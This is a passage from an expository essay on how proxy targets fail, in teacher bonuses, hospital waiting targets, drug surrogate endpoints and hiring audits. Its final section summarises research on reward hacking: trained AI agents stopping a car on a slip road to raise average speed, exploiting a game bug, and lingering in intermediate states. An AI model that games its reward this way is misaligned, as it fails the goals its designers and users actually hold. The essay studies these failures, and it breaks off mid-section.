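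The benefits lasted where teachers earned bonuses for their own pupils. Children who spent all five years of primary school under that scheme finished 0.52 standard deviations ahead in science and 0.3 ahead in social studies. The shared bonuses had smaller effects, which were no longer significant by the end of primary school.

Results from other countries are less encouraging. Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite a trial in Kenya where bonuses raised test scores, but pupils did not keep the gains after the scheme ended. The researchers there thought teachers had worked for short-term scores at the expense of long-term learning, although the effects of most education programmes fade once the programmes end. Muralidharan and Sundararaman also cite trials in New York and Tennessee where bonuses had no effect on learning.

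England's target for emergency departments had a more serious omission, because it covered time but not whether patients survived. From 2004, hospitals had to discharge, admit or transfer 98 per cent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, a share the government later lowered to 95 per cent. Managers who did badly could lose their jobs, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*. A nurse seeing patients at the door was not enough to meet this target, but a doctor could help meet it by admitting a patient who did not need a bed.

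Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, measured the target's effects by studying how patients' departures bunched just before the four-hour limit. Suppose that without a target about 100 patients would leave in each ten-minute period. If 180 leave in the last ten minutes before the limit and far fewer than 100 in the periods after it, hospitals have probably hurried some patients through. Researchers can work out how hurrying affected these patients by estimating what would have happened to them without the target.

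The target shortened affected patients' time in the department by 21 minutes. Doctors also gave them more intensive treatment and admitted more of them, which raised costs. Deaths fell by 14 per cent. The target left out both cost and survival, and it seems to have worsened cost but improved survival, which mattered far more.

The extra treatment might have saved these patients, much more than the shorter wait did. Gruber and colleagues think the wait was more important. They compared groups of patients and found that mortality fell most in the groups whose waits were cut most, but not in those whose admissions rose most. In a summary for the economics website VoxEU, they call this strong evidence but say the comparison between groups is not causal.

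Later evidence also suggests that waiting is dangerous. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* reports on a study of more than five million patients in England between 2016 and 2018. The study found one extra death within 30 days for every 82 patients who waited six to eight hours for admission. It was observational, but it makes the earlier result easier to believe.

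### What separates harm from benefit

The effect of a target on the requirements it leaves out depends heavily on whether the rewarded and unrewarded work draw on the same resources. A doctor who spends part of an appointment recording whether a diabetic patient smokes has less time left for anything else. If Lu is right that nursing homes did not cut their resources, they may have improved their published measures by using staff time that would have gone to other care. An Indian teacher who stayed late to teach arithmetic, by contrast, used her evening rather than time for other lessons. Whoever sets a target can sometimes learn more by asking where the extra effort will come from than by asking how important the omitted requirements are.

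Success on the target can also make the other requirements easier to meet, and in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model the bonus should then be stronger. Reading helps with science, and a patient who sees a doctor sooner is more likely to survive. By contrast, checking a diabetic's blood pressure does nothing for the thyroid of a patient with dementia. The British doctors' work may have had some spillovers too. In the third year they recorded the weight of 77 per cent of patients with osteoarthritis, compared with a projected 70 per cent, even though the scheme did not reward it, possibly because they had got into the habit of weighing patients.

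Slack, meaning spare time or resources that nobody is using well, lets an agent improve the target without taking anything from the requirements it leaves out. In Neth's example, a principal with happiness and beauty both at 2 is using 8 of the 20 units of resources, so the robot can double happiness without reducing beauty. When both are at 3, she is using 16 units, and the robot can raise happiness by only 0.58. Many Indian schools were probably more like the first case, while a well-run medical practice with a full waiting room is more like the second. It is therefore risky to copy a successful scheme from a place where people had time to spare to one where they do not.

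The damage also depends on how far the agent optimizes its target. Once the robot has no spare resources, it has to give up more and more beauty for each further bit of happiness. The rate of exchange is 4 units of beauty per unit of happiness at (4, 2), 9 at (4.17, 1), and 19 at (4.25, 0). The robot makes all these exchanges because its target leaves out beauty. A principal who stopped rewarding happiness at 4 would avoid the worst of them. Starting from (2, 2), she would finish with a utility of 6 instead of 4.25.

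The real schemes had limits of this sort. The British scheme paid nothing extra once a practice reached an upper threshold, and English hospitals could exceed four hours for a few patients, presumably including some of those who were hardest to treat quickly. These limits may partly explain why none of the studies found anything like the collapse in the theorem.

But the British results do not fit this explanation perfectly. Most practices passed the upper thresholds for most rewarded activities in the first year, so they had little to gain from doing more of them afterwards. Yet unrewarded care did not fall behind its trend until the second and third years. Doctors may have had to keep working on the rewarded activities to stay above the thresholds, since most of the checks had to be repeated regularly. Or the trend may have been slowing anyway. An evaluation after the first year would have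 found large improvements in rewarded care and no harm to the rest.

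## Whether a proxy can be tested before it becomes a target

A principal wants to know whether a measure is sound before paying anyone to improve it. Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades, because they often want to know whether a drug saves lives without waiting for data on deaths.

### Surrogate endpoints

An endpoint is the result that a clinical trial compares between treated and untreated patients. A clinical endpoint describes how a patient feels, functions or survives. A surrogate endpoint is a laboratory measurement or physical sign that researchers use in its place, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. Lowering blood pressure brings no immediate benefit to the patient, as Ellenberg (1993) notes in *Surrogate endpoints*, but trials have shown that it makes heart attacks and strokes less likely.

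Surrogate measures save time and money. A trial of finasteride, a drug that might prevent prostate cancer, could have needed more than 50,000 men to detect a fall in deaths or symptoms. Looking for cancer in biopsies instead cut that number to about a third, according to Fleming and DeMets's *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996). But many older men have small prostate cancers that never make them ill, so the drug could reduce positive biopsies without helping anyone.

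A surrogate becomes a target when a firm can get a drug approved by improving it, because the firm then has reason to develop whichever compounds move the surrogate most. A treatment's effect on the surrogate has to predict its effect on the clinical endpoint. Correlation between the surrogate and patients' health is not enough, or as Fleming and DeMets put it, "a correlate does not a surrogate make". Baker's condition for a good bonus requires the same of a performance measure.

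### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice turned this demand into something researchers could test. On his definition, as *Informed decision‐making* explains it, a surrogate is good if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. Let *Z* be the treatment a patient receives, *S* the surrogate and *T* the true endpoint. In simplified form, his two main criteria are:

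P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*)

P(*T* | *S*) ≠ P(*T*)

The upper line means that once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate reading, learning which treatment she received does not help to predict what will happen to her. The whole effect of the treatment has to show up in the surrogate. The lower line means that the surrogate does help to predict the outcome. (Prentice used hazard rates, the risk of an event at each moment for people who have escaped it so far. His version of the upper line is *λ*(*t* | *S*, *Z*) = *λ*(*t* | *S*).)

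If a treatment leaves the surrogate unchanged, surrogate readings will have the same distribution in treated and untreated patients. Since the outcome depends on the treatment only through the surrogate, outcomes will have the same distribution too. To conclude that a treatment which changes the surrogate also changes the outcome, Prentice had to assume further that the change in the surrogate alters the average risk. Otherwise the treatment might help some patients and harm as many others.

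Suppose 1,000 patients take a new heart drug and 1,000 take a placebo. Four per cent of patients with a regular heartbeat die, and 10 per cent of those with an irregular one die. Half of the placebo group have a regular heartbeat, so 70 of that group die. The drug raises the share with a regular heartbeat to 90 per cent, and if Prentice's criteria hold, only 46 of the patients who take it die. But if the drug also damages the heart in some other way that adds five percentage points to each of these patients' risk of death, 96 die, although 90 per cent still have a regular heartbeat.

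The damage would show up in a comparison of patients with regular heartbeats, where 9 per cent of those on the drug die, compared with 4 per cent of those on the placebo. Researchers can make this comparison only by counting deaths, and then they no longer need the surrogate to judge this drug. The comparison does give them evidence about the next drug, if it works in a similar way.

The comparison has its own weaknesses. Researchers usually accept that a surrogate meets Prentice's main criterion if the treatment's effect on the outcome is no longer statistically significant after they adjust for the surrogate, as *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* describes. In a small trial, an effect can easily lose significance even though it still exists. Patients whose hearts beat regularly without a drug may also be healthier than those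 who need one, so comparing them can mislead for the reason Kruskal gave about Berkeley's departments. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the main criterion a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* judges Prentice's criteria important in concept but of limited use in practice.

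### How a surrogate fails

Fleming and DeMets drew four causal diagrams of how a surrogate can fail, labelled A to D.

- **A.** The disease affects the surrogate and the outcome separately. A treatment can then improve the surrogate without touching whatever harms the patient, as a cold bath lowers the temperature of someone with an infection.
- **B.** The disease harms the patient by several routes, and the treatment blocks only the one that runs through the surrogate. The surrogate makes the treatment look better than it is.
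- **C.** The treatment works by a route that the surrogate does not register. A good drug looks useless.
- **D.** The treatment does something else to the patient, unrelated to the disease, which may cancel the benefit or outweigh it.

In AnthonyMouse's terms, the surrogate in A is misaligned, while D is closer to an omission. In D, the drug may have the effect the surrogate indicates, but the surrogate doesn't measure the drug's effects on the rest of the body. A single proxy can fail in both ways. Even a surrogate that lies on the only route from disease to death can fail as in D, which Fleming and DeMets consider the most important of the four cases.

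Even without any of these faults, the improvement in the surrogate may be too small or too brief to help. Fleming and DeMets admit that they can only speculate about which diagram applies to each failure they review, because nobody fully understands the diseases or the drugs. If experts cannot explain a surrogate's failure from the biology even afterwards, they are unlikely to be able to predict from the biology alone that a surrogate will be reliable.

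### Suppressing irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, many people have extra, irregular heartbeats that start in the lower chambers. Patients with such arrhythmias had almost four times the usual risk of dying from heart complications, so doctors expected suppressing the extra beats to save lives. The drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppressed them well. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved all three for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias, and more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them.

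The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) then tested whether the drugs saved lives. Its researchers first checked that one of the drugs suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. The drug had therefore improved the surrogate in every patient compared. The table shows how many patients died on encainide or flecainide over an average of ten months. The causes of death come from *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991), and the totals come from NEJM Journal Watch (1991).

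| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs killed about one in 21 patients who took them. Most of the extra deaths came from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, and the investigators could not explain how this happened. The trial continued with moricizine alone, but *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that the researchers stopped that part early too, after too many patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on the drug.

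Nobody doubted the fourfold difference in risk. Doctors could have confirmed it in many more patients without learning anything about the drugs, because those patients would have had more or fewer irregular beats for reasons other than taking flecainide.

### Three ways to lower cholesterol

A sceptic might reply that irregular beats were simply a poor surrogate that nobody had tested properly. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol is a much better one. Regulators accept a fall in LDL as evidence that a drug prevents heart attacks and strokes. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) use LDL as their example of a validated surrogate in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*.

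Pfizer's drug torcetrapib lowered LDL and raised high-density lipoprotein (HDL), the "good" cholesterol, which tends to be higher in people with less heart disease. In a trial of 15,067 high-risk patients, everyone took a statin, an established cholesterol drug, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL had risen by 72 per cent and LDL had fallen by 25 per cent in the torcetrapib group. Pfizer stopped the trial early, when 82 patients had died on the combination and 51 on the statin alone, MDedge reported. In the full analysis, patients on torcetrapib had a 25 per cent higher risk of a major cardiovascular event and a 58 per cent higher risk of death.

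Compare this with the earlier cholesterol trials that Fleming and DeMets review:

| Treatment | Effect on cholesterol | Effect on deaths from all causes |
|---|---|---|
| Simvastatin, a statin | Total down 25% | Down 30% |
| 50 trials of diets, hormones and various drugs, combined | Total down 10% | Up 1% |
| Torcetrapib added to a statin | LDL down 25%, HDL up 72% | Up 58% |

In the 50 older trials, deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9 per cent, roughly as the cholesterol readings would have suggested, but those readings gave no sign of the 24 per cent rise in deaths from other causes. Torcetrapib raised patients' blood pressure by 5.4 points and disturbed the salts in their blood, so it probably had effects beyond cholesterol, although the researchers could not rule out that its action on cholesterol was itself harmful. A firm that monitored blood pressure as well as cholesterol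 would at least have had a warning.

The relationship between a surrogate and the outcome it stands for should be steady across treatments. Statisticians check this by collecting many trials and comparing each treatment's effect on the surrogate with its effect on the outcome. According to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, surrogates often predict which patients will do well, but much more rarely predict which treatments will work. One reason it gives is that treatments affect patients without going through the surrogate.

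Most entries in the FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* specify the mechanism by which a drug has to work, and the agency warns that a surrogate suitable for one programme may not suit another. But the entry for high blood pressure is "mechanism agnostic", because drugs with many different mechanisms have used that surrogate. Blood pressure is trusted more than most surrogates because researchers have lowered it in several ways and counted how many patients then had strokes. Even so, Fleming and DeMets thought in 1996 that the evidence from low-dose diuretics was not enough to justify relying on blood pressure when testing calcium channel blockers, a newer type of drug.

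### Composite endpoints

The torcetrapib researchers used patient outcomes, rather than cholesterol, as their main result. They measured how long each patient went before any one of four events: death from coronary heart disease, a heart attack, a stroke, or a hospital stay for unstable angina (chest pain that can lead to a heart attack). This is a composite endpoint, which combines several outcomes so that a trial has more events to count. The FDA's draft guidance for drug companies, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), classes major adverse cardiovascular events, a common composite of this kind, as a clinical endpoint.

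A composite measure made up of harms such as strokes does not need the kind of validation Prentice described, because its parts are themselves harms to patients, not predictors of harm. But it can still mislead, because the total does not show which part has changed.

In the DREAM trial, published in 2006, 5,269 people with raised blood sugar took either rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, or a placebo. The endpoint was a composite of developing diabetes or dying, and it occurred in 306 people on the drug and 686 on the placebo. Almost the whole difference came from diagnoses of diabetes. Only 30 people died on the drug and 33 on the placebo, though someone who read only the summary might think the drug had saved hundreds of lives. Doctors diagnose diabetes by measuring blood sugar, which the drug lowers, so the least serious part of the composite was also the part most like a surrogate. Heart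 failure, which was not in the composite, developed in 14 people on the drug and two on the placebo.

DREAM's composite left out a requirement and counted a new diagnosis as heavily as a death. A target made of components can have either fault. Neth describes the second in formulas that include the right features with the wrong weights. Researchers can deal with both by adding what is missing and reporting each component separately. Similarly, under the FDA draft, when a company relies on a single trial, a heart drug should ideally show an effect on heart attacks and on strokes, each considered separately.

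### Approving drugs on surrogates

Despite their record, surrogates are now the basis for more than half of all drug approvals by the FDA and its European counterpart, according to reviews that *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* cites. US law distinguishes surrogates known to predict a benefit, which can support ordinary approval, from those only "reasonably likely" to do so, which can support accelerated approval. Accelerated approval in effect lets a proxy become a target before it is tested, because a company may sell its drug for a serious disease straight away but must then carry out a further trial to confirm the benefit.

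Early approval can be sensible for people who would otherwise die waiting. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2022 early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life, an average of about three and a half months each. But early approval depends on later trials to confirm the benefit, and the FDA has become stricter about this. It withdrew six cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021 and 25 more between 2021 and early 2026. A change in the law in late 2022 also lets it require that the confirmatory trial be under way when it grants the approval.

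However, many of the confirmations rely on surrogates too. AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* summarises a study by Liu and others of all 50 accelerated approvals outside cancer from 2013 to 2024. The FDA had converted 19 of them to regular approval, ten based on surrogates, and seven of the 19 drugs had used the same endpoint both times. Fortune (2024) reported that, of 46 cancer drugs given accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017, the FDA converted 63 per cent, although only 43 per cent had shown a clinical benefit. Repeating a trial with the same surrogate provides useful confirmation that the drug affects the surrogate, but it does not test whether patients benefit, which was the main doubt.

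Liu told Craven (*Study*, 2025) that the FDA cannot require further trials after converting an approval, and that companies have little incentive to run them because the result might be negative. Rewarding a proxy may therefore give the people best placed to test it a reason not to.

Drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease, show how weak a surrogate the FDA can accept. Patients lack the protein dystrophin. People with a milder disease, Becker muscular dystrophy, typically make 10 to 50 per cent of the normal amount, and key FDA staff thought a drug would have to reach at least 10 per cent to be reasonably likely to help. In 2016 the agency approved Exondys 51, which had produced less than 1 per cent of the normal amount. Its maker, Sarepta, has still not delivered the confirmatory data for it. In November 2025 the company published trials of two similar drugs. Patients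 who had taken them for 96 weeks were not significantly better at climbing stairs than those on a placebo, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues.

In its June 2026 draft, the FDA says it prefers clinical endpoints "when feasible" and describes surrogates as an alternative that companies must justify with evidence about drug effects. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that this could reflect a wider change in the agency's attitude to accelerated approval. Such a change might have less effect than expected, because most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals that extended existing drugs to new uses on the basis of surrogates, according to a study described in RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in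 oncology*.

### Predicting cost to find need

Some proxies fail tests that are much cheaper than a clinical trial. Many American hospitals use software to choose which patients with complex needs will get extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used algorithm at a large teaching hospital. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care in the coming year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

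Sicker patients generally cost more to treat, but cost also depends on whether people can get care. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an algorithm that scored patients by predicted cost gave them lower scores. At the score that automatically put a patient forward for a care programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. If the two groups had been equally sick at each score, the share of Black patients among those put forward would have risen from 18 per cent to 47 per cent.

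The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so testing its accuracy at predicting cost would not have revealed the fault. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing the algorithm's scores with patients' diagnoses and laboratory results, which were closer to the goal. The hospital already held those records, so the comparison was possible before any patient was turned away. When the researchers retrained the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost, the bias fell by 84 per cent.

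The comparison worked because the proxy was already bad before anyone tried to influence it, which John and colleagues would call an open failure. It could not have shown what would happen once people had a reason to change the data. A clinic that wanted more of its patients in the programme could record every minor condition it found, making the count of chronic illnesses a worse guide to need. The records may also miss illnesses in people who rarely see a doctor, so the true gap may well have been larger.

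### Sending matched applications

Researchers who suspect discrimination in hiring can send employers invented CVs that are equally good on average, with names assigned at random, which is a better test than looking for a second set of records. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 such CVs in answer to job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Employers called back 9.7 per cent of the CVs with typically white names (about one in ten) and 6.5 per cent of those with typically Black names (about one in fifteen).

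The confounders that affect a workforce's make-up can't explain this gap, but employers may read a name as a sign of social class as well as race. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing names that suggest similar class backgrounds.

Testing a single firm for discrimination takes many job applications. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, up to 1,000 each. Black names reduced the chance of a reply by an average of 2.1 percentage points, and a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the replies lost.

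If the regulator made equal replies a target, a firm could meet it by removing names from applications before anyone read them. That would be an improvement, since equal treatment at this stage is part of what the regulator wants. But the firm could keep rejecting Black applicants at interview, which the experiment can't test because its applicants are invented. The experiment's measure is therefore much better than the misaligned one it replaces, but it is incomplete.

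### Evidence for a proxy and for a component

The best evidence for a proxy comes from measuring the goal after interventions that change the proxy in different ways. Success with one intervention is weak evidence about the others. Simvastatin's record, for example, would have been a poor reason to trust torcetrapib. Similarly, a rise in test scores after a school hires more teachers is weak evidence of what will happen if it pays its existing teachers for higher scores.

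Proxies are also harder to test on people than on drugs. A molecule has a fixed set of effects, which a trial can reveal even if nobody understands them, but a hospital manager who learns that her budget depends on a number can think of a way to improve it that nobody has tried. A principal should therefore test the reward along with the measure. She can offer the reward to some randomly chosen agents and use a more expensive method to measure the outcome she wants. The trial of teachers' bonuses in Andhra Pradesh did this for subjects that the bonuses left out. Such a trial must last long enough for people to learn how the scheme works, and it will still miss tricks that become worthwhile only when the rewards are larger.

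A measure is a component of a goal if the goal can't be met without it, and this can often be checked without an experiment. Many people with irregular heartbeats live to old age, and even one such patient is enough to show that survival doesn't directly require suppressing the irregular beats. A stroke is itself a serious illness, so preventing strokes is part of the goal of avoiding serious illness, however a drug achieves it.

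Passing this test does not show how much a given improvement in a measure is worth. Muscles seem to need dystrophin, so restoring it looks more like a component of a cure than reducing irregular heartbeats did. But a patient who needs a tenth of the normal amount may gain nothing from a hundredth, and researchers could find that out only by testing physical abilities such as climbing stairs.

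## What AI systems do when trained on proxies and components

Unlike health ministries and schools, AI researchers can write down a goal exactly, train a system on a flawed version of it, and measure how much of the real goal the system achieves. They can then repeat the experiment with a different flaw or a larger system.

The usual training method is reinforcement learning. The system acts in a game, a simulation or a conversation, and a program gives the result a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the system's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that actions which earned more than usual become more likely. Suppose a self-driving car waiting to join a motorway earns 7 points when it merges and 9 when it waits, and its average so far is 8. The algorithm makes waiting slightly more likely and merging slightly less likely. Over many rounds, this produces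 a policy, a rule for choosing actions. The adjustments depend only on the reward, not on what the engineers hoped it would stand for.

### Nine flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained neural networks on flawed rewards in four simulators: motorway traffic with a few self-driving cars, a city's response to Covid, insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes, and Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane over a river. For each simulator, they wrote a "true" reward to represent the goal and then flawed rewards, nine in all. The networks varied in size, and the largest had at least a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest.

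With five of the nine, larger networks scored lower on the true reward. In four of those five, the true reward fell suddenly at a certain size because the larger networks used a different strategy.

One of the sudden falls came when the researchers rewarded average speed instead of short commutes. In the simulator, small networks merged the car they controlled onto the motorway, but large ones stopped it on the slip road. Suppose ten cars have 8 kilometres to travel, with nine on the motorway and the AI's car on the slip road. If the AI's car merges, all ten travel at 80 kilometres an hour and arrive in 6 minutes. If it stops, the other nine travel at 100 and arrive in under 5 minutes. Stopping raises the average speed from 80 to 90, even though the tenth car never arrives.

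Pan and colleagues classified the flaws by how the two formulas differed, so average speed falls in the same class as a Covid reward that ignored political cost. AnthonyMouse's distinction separates them, because average speed is a proxy and the Covid reward has an omission. The table sorts all nine cases by AnthonyMouse's distinction.

| Fault | Flawed reward | Did the true reward fall? | Suddenly? |
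|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Proxy | Surviving in Riverraid with few shots, instead of scoring points | No | No |
| Proxy with a gap | Speed near the merge only | Yes | Yes |
| Omission | Covid response without political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Omission | Risk of low blood sugar, without the cost of insulin | Yes | No |
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
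| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for accelerating | No | No |
| Wrong weights | Too little weight on health in the Covid response | No | No |
| Wrong weights | Too little weight on smooth flying in Riverraid | No | No |

The reward in the insulin case was a component of the goal rather than a proxy for it. The goal was to keep down the total cost to a patient with little money, but the reward only discouraged emergency visits and left out the cost of insulin. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. The larger networks lowered the risk of an emergency but used so much insulin that the patient would have paid more overall.

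The nine cases don't show that omissions do more harm than pure proxies, or that wrong weights do less. Both omissions lowered the true reward, as did one of the two pure proxies and one of the four cases with wrong weights. But if the five harmful results had fallen at random among the nine cases, both omissions would have been harmful 28 per cent of the time, and no more than one of the wrong-weight cases would have been harmful 17 per cent of the time. The researchers also chose how severe to make each flaw, and a large error in the weights could easily do more damage than a trivial omission.

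The failures differed in what the principal gained. Larger networks in the Covid simulator imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. The city wanted both, but the early restrictions were unpopular because residents faced strict rules while few people were visibly ill. The traffic planners also got the higher average speed they had asked for, but they had wanted it only as a sign of shorter commutes.

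A reward marked "No" in the table can still be unsafe. In Riverraid, larger networks flew the plane better, survived longer and collected points on the way, so rewarding survival generally raised the score. But some of them found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where they could survive without playing. When the researchers trained a network for longer with too little weight on smooth flying, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

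Pan and colleagues also tried to catch bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller network that people had checked. Every detector they tried scored under 60 per cent on at least one task, where guessing would score 50. The networks in these experiments were tiny by today's standards, but the results are still a good reason not to trust a smooth trend, because they show that a system can get better at its target for a long time and then abruptly start to fail the goal.

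### Why the correlation breaks

Pan and colleagues tested whether the harmful rewards were just bad proxies by measuring how each flawed reward correlated with the true one over 30 runs of a policy. Only average speed correlated negatively. The other harmful rewards correlated positively, often strongly.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used the same traffic simulator and found that average speed correlated positively with short commutes. The two results are compatible because they were measured under different driving behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues had the cars drive as people normally do, and people rarely park on a slip road to let others go faster. Pan and colleagues used policies that they were training, or had just begun to train, to raise average speed.

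Laidlaw and colleagues build this dependence into their definition. They start from a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving, and call a reward a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation, *r*, with the true reward in the situations that the reference policy reaches. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy achieves less true reward than the reference policy. The definition excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies, such as the negative of the true reward, and sets a clear threshold for failure, since it compares the optimised policy with the one the engineers could have kept.

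The proxy breaks down because a correlation over ordinary driving carries no information about situations that ordinary drivers never get into. An optimiser searches for whatever scores highest, so if the proxy is badly wrong in any of these situations, the search tends to end up there.

Their remedy is to reward the proxy but penalise the system for straying from the reference policy. Let *P* be the gain in the proxy reward over the reference policy, and *G* the gain in the true reward, each in standard deviations. Let *D* measure how far the trained system has strayed. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that:

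*G* ≥ (*P* − √((1 − *r*²)*D*)) / *r*

*D* is the ratio of how often the trained system reaches a situation to how often the reference policy did, averaged over the situations the trained system reaches, minus 1. If these situations are five times as common on average, *D* is 4. With a correlation of 0.8, a gain of 1.5 on the proxy then guarantees a gain of at least 0.375 in the true reward. If the same gain on the proxy required a *D* of 9, the lower limit would be −0.375, and the true reward might have fallen.

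Companies that train chatbots already use a penalty of this type, but it compares the actions that two policies choose, not the situations they lead to. In the diabetes simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time is close to the reference policy in its actions, yet the patient's blood sugar can drift far outside the healthy range. The table gives the true reward that different policies earned, with higher numbers better. The penalty in the fourth column is on situations. (For the chatbot, the two kinds of penalty come to the same thing.)

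| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Covid response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tried |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every setting, the reference policy did better than training on the proxy alone but worse than training with the penalty added. The size of the improvement varied widely. Using training on the true reward as a rough measure of what was achievable, the penalty produced 84 per cent of the possible gain in traffic, 86 per cent in diabetes and 11 per cent in the Covid response. For diabetes, Laidlaw and colleagues had swapped Pan's rewards, so that health was now the goal and the proxy favoured saving money.

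The poor result in the Covid setting may be due to its proxy, which omits political cost. Keeping a system close to a reference policy protects an omitted requirement only as well as that policy already met it, and gives the system no incentive to meet it better. But only one of the five settings has a clear omission, so the result could also be poor because the Covid simulator is harder.

Some of the improvement may also be difficult to reproduce outside a simulator. Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that worked best, and engineers who can't observe the true reward can't find that strength by trying several. Their theory does suggest a strength, but it depends on *r*, and estimating *r* still requires somebody to judge a sample of ordinary behaviour by the goal itself. In the chatbot experiment, the "true" reward was only a score from a larger learned model.

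*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) proposes instead to discount the reward wherever the system's estimates, or its human raters, disagree. In grid worlds and simulated robot tasks with artificial raters, this cut reward hacking by up to 93.6 per cent. The method relies on the reward being least accurate where disagreement is greatest. Raters who have all forgotten the same requirement won't disagree about it, so the method seems better suited to misaligned rewards than to incomplete ones.

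### Rewarding a step on the way

The spaceship buyer could safely treat speed as a component, although it was only a means of arriving, because every gain in speed shortened the journey. Other means are needed only temporarily. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that rewarding one of these can lead to very bad results.

Their example is a world with three states. The system starts in a waiting state, which it leaves after, say, 100 steps on average. It then enters a middle state, where it loses one point per step. From there it can move to the goal, which earns 100 points, and then return to the start. A full round takes 102 steps and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step.

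Now suppose the designer wants to encourage progress and rewards the middle state with one point instead of deducting one. A full round now scores 101, or 0.99 a step, but staying in the middle state scores 1 a step, so the system stays there forever. By the true reward, it loses a point at every step, which is the worst possible result in this world. The bonus that caused this was a hundredth of the reward for reaching the goal.

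Reaching the goal requires one step in the middle state, but a second step there is wasted. A designer who asked only whether the goal could be met without the middle state would wrongly conclude that it was safe to reward. She also has to ask whether more of it is always better.

Marklund and colleagues prove that any confusion of means with ends in a reward, however slight, will cause this if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. They identify two conditions that make a setting vulnerable: the system can't return to the goal often, and it can easily linger in a state that leads towards the goal but is worth little in itself.

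The confusion arises naturally when engineers learn a reward from people's choices. In a common method, people watch two short clips of behaviour and say which they prefer. Engineers then fit the reward as if people judged only what happens in each clip, but people also consider where a clip is leading. Someone watching a game will prefer the clip in which the player has nearly reached the key, so the learned reward gives points for nearly reaching it. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a system with a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to the key and stayed there.

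Marklund and colleagues imagine a more serious case, an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists often begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then gradually lengthen the period. If the learned reward credits each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, the system may earn the most reward by keeping the patient practising one-minute abstentions indefinitely.

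Designers can sometimes avoid the problem while still rewarding progress. Marklund and colleagues cite a method from 1999 for adding rewards without changing which policies are best. It adds reward when the system moves closer to the goal and subtracts the same amount when it moves away, so waiting or going round in circles brings no extra reward. But the designer has to know that she is rewarding a means rather than an end, and a reward that a computer has fitted to thousands of human choices doesn't show which parts are means.

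### Scores learned from preferences

Companies use the same approach to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and engineers fit a reward model, a second AI system that gives each answer a score, to predict their choices. If two answers score *s*₁ and *s*₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is:

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*s*₁ − *s*₂))

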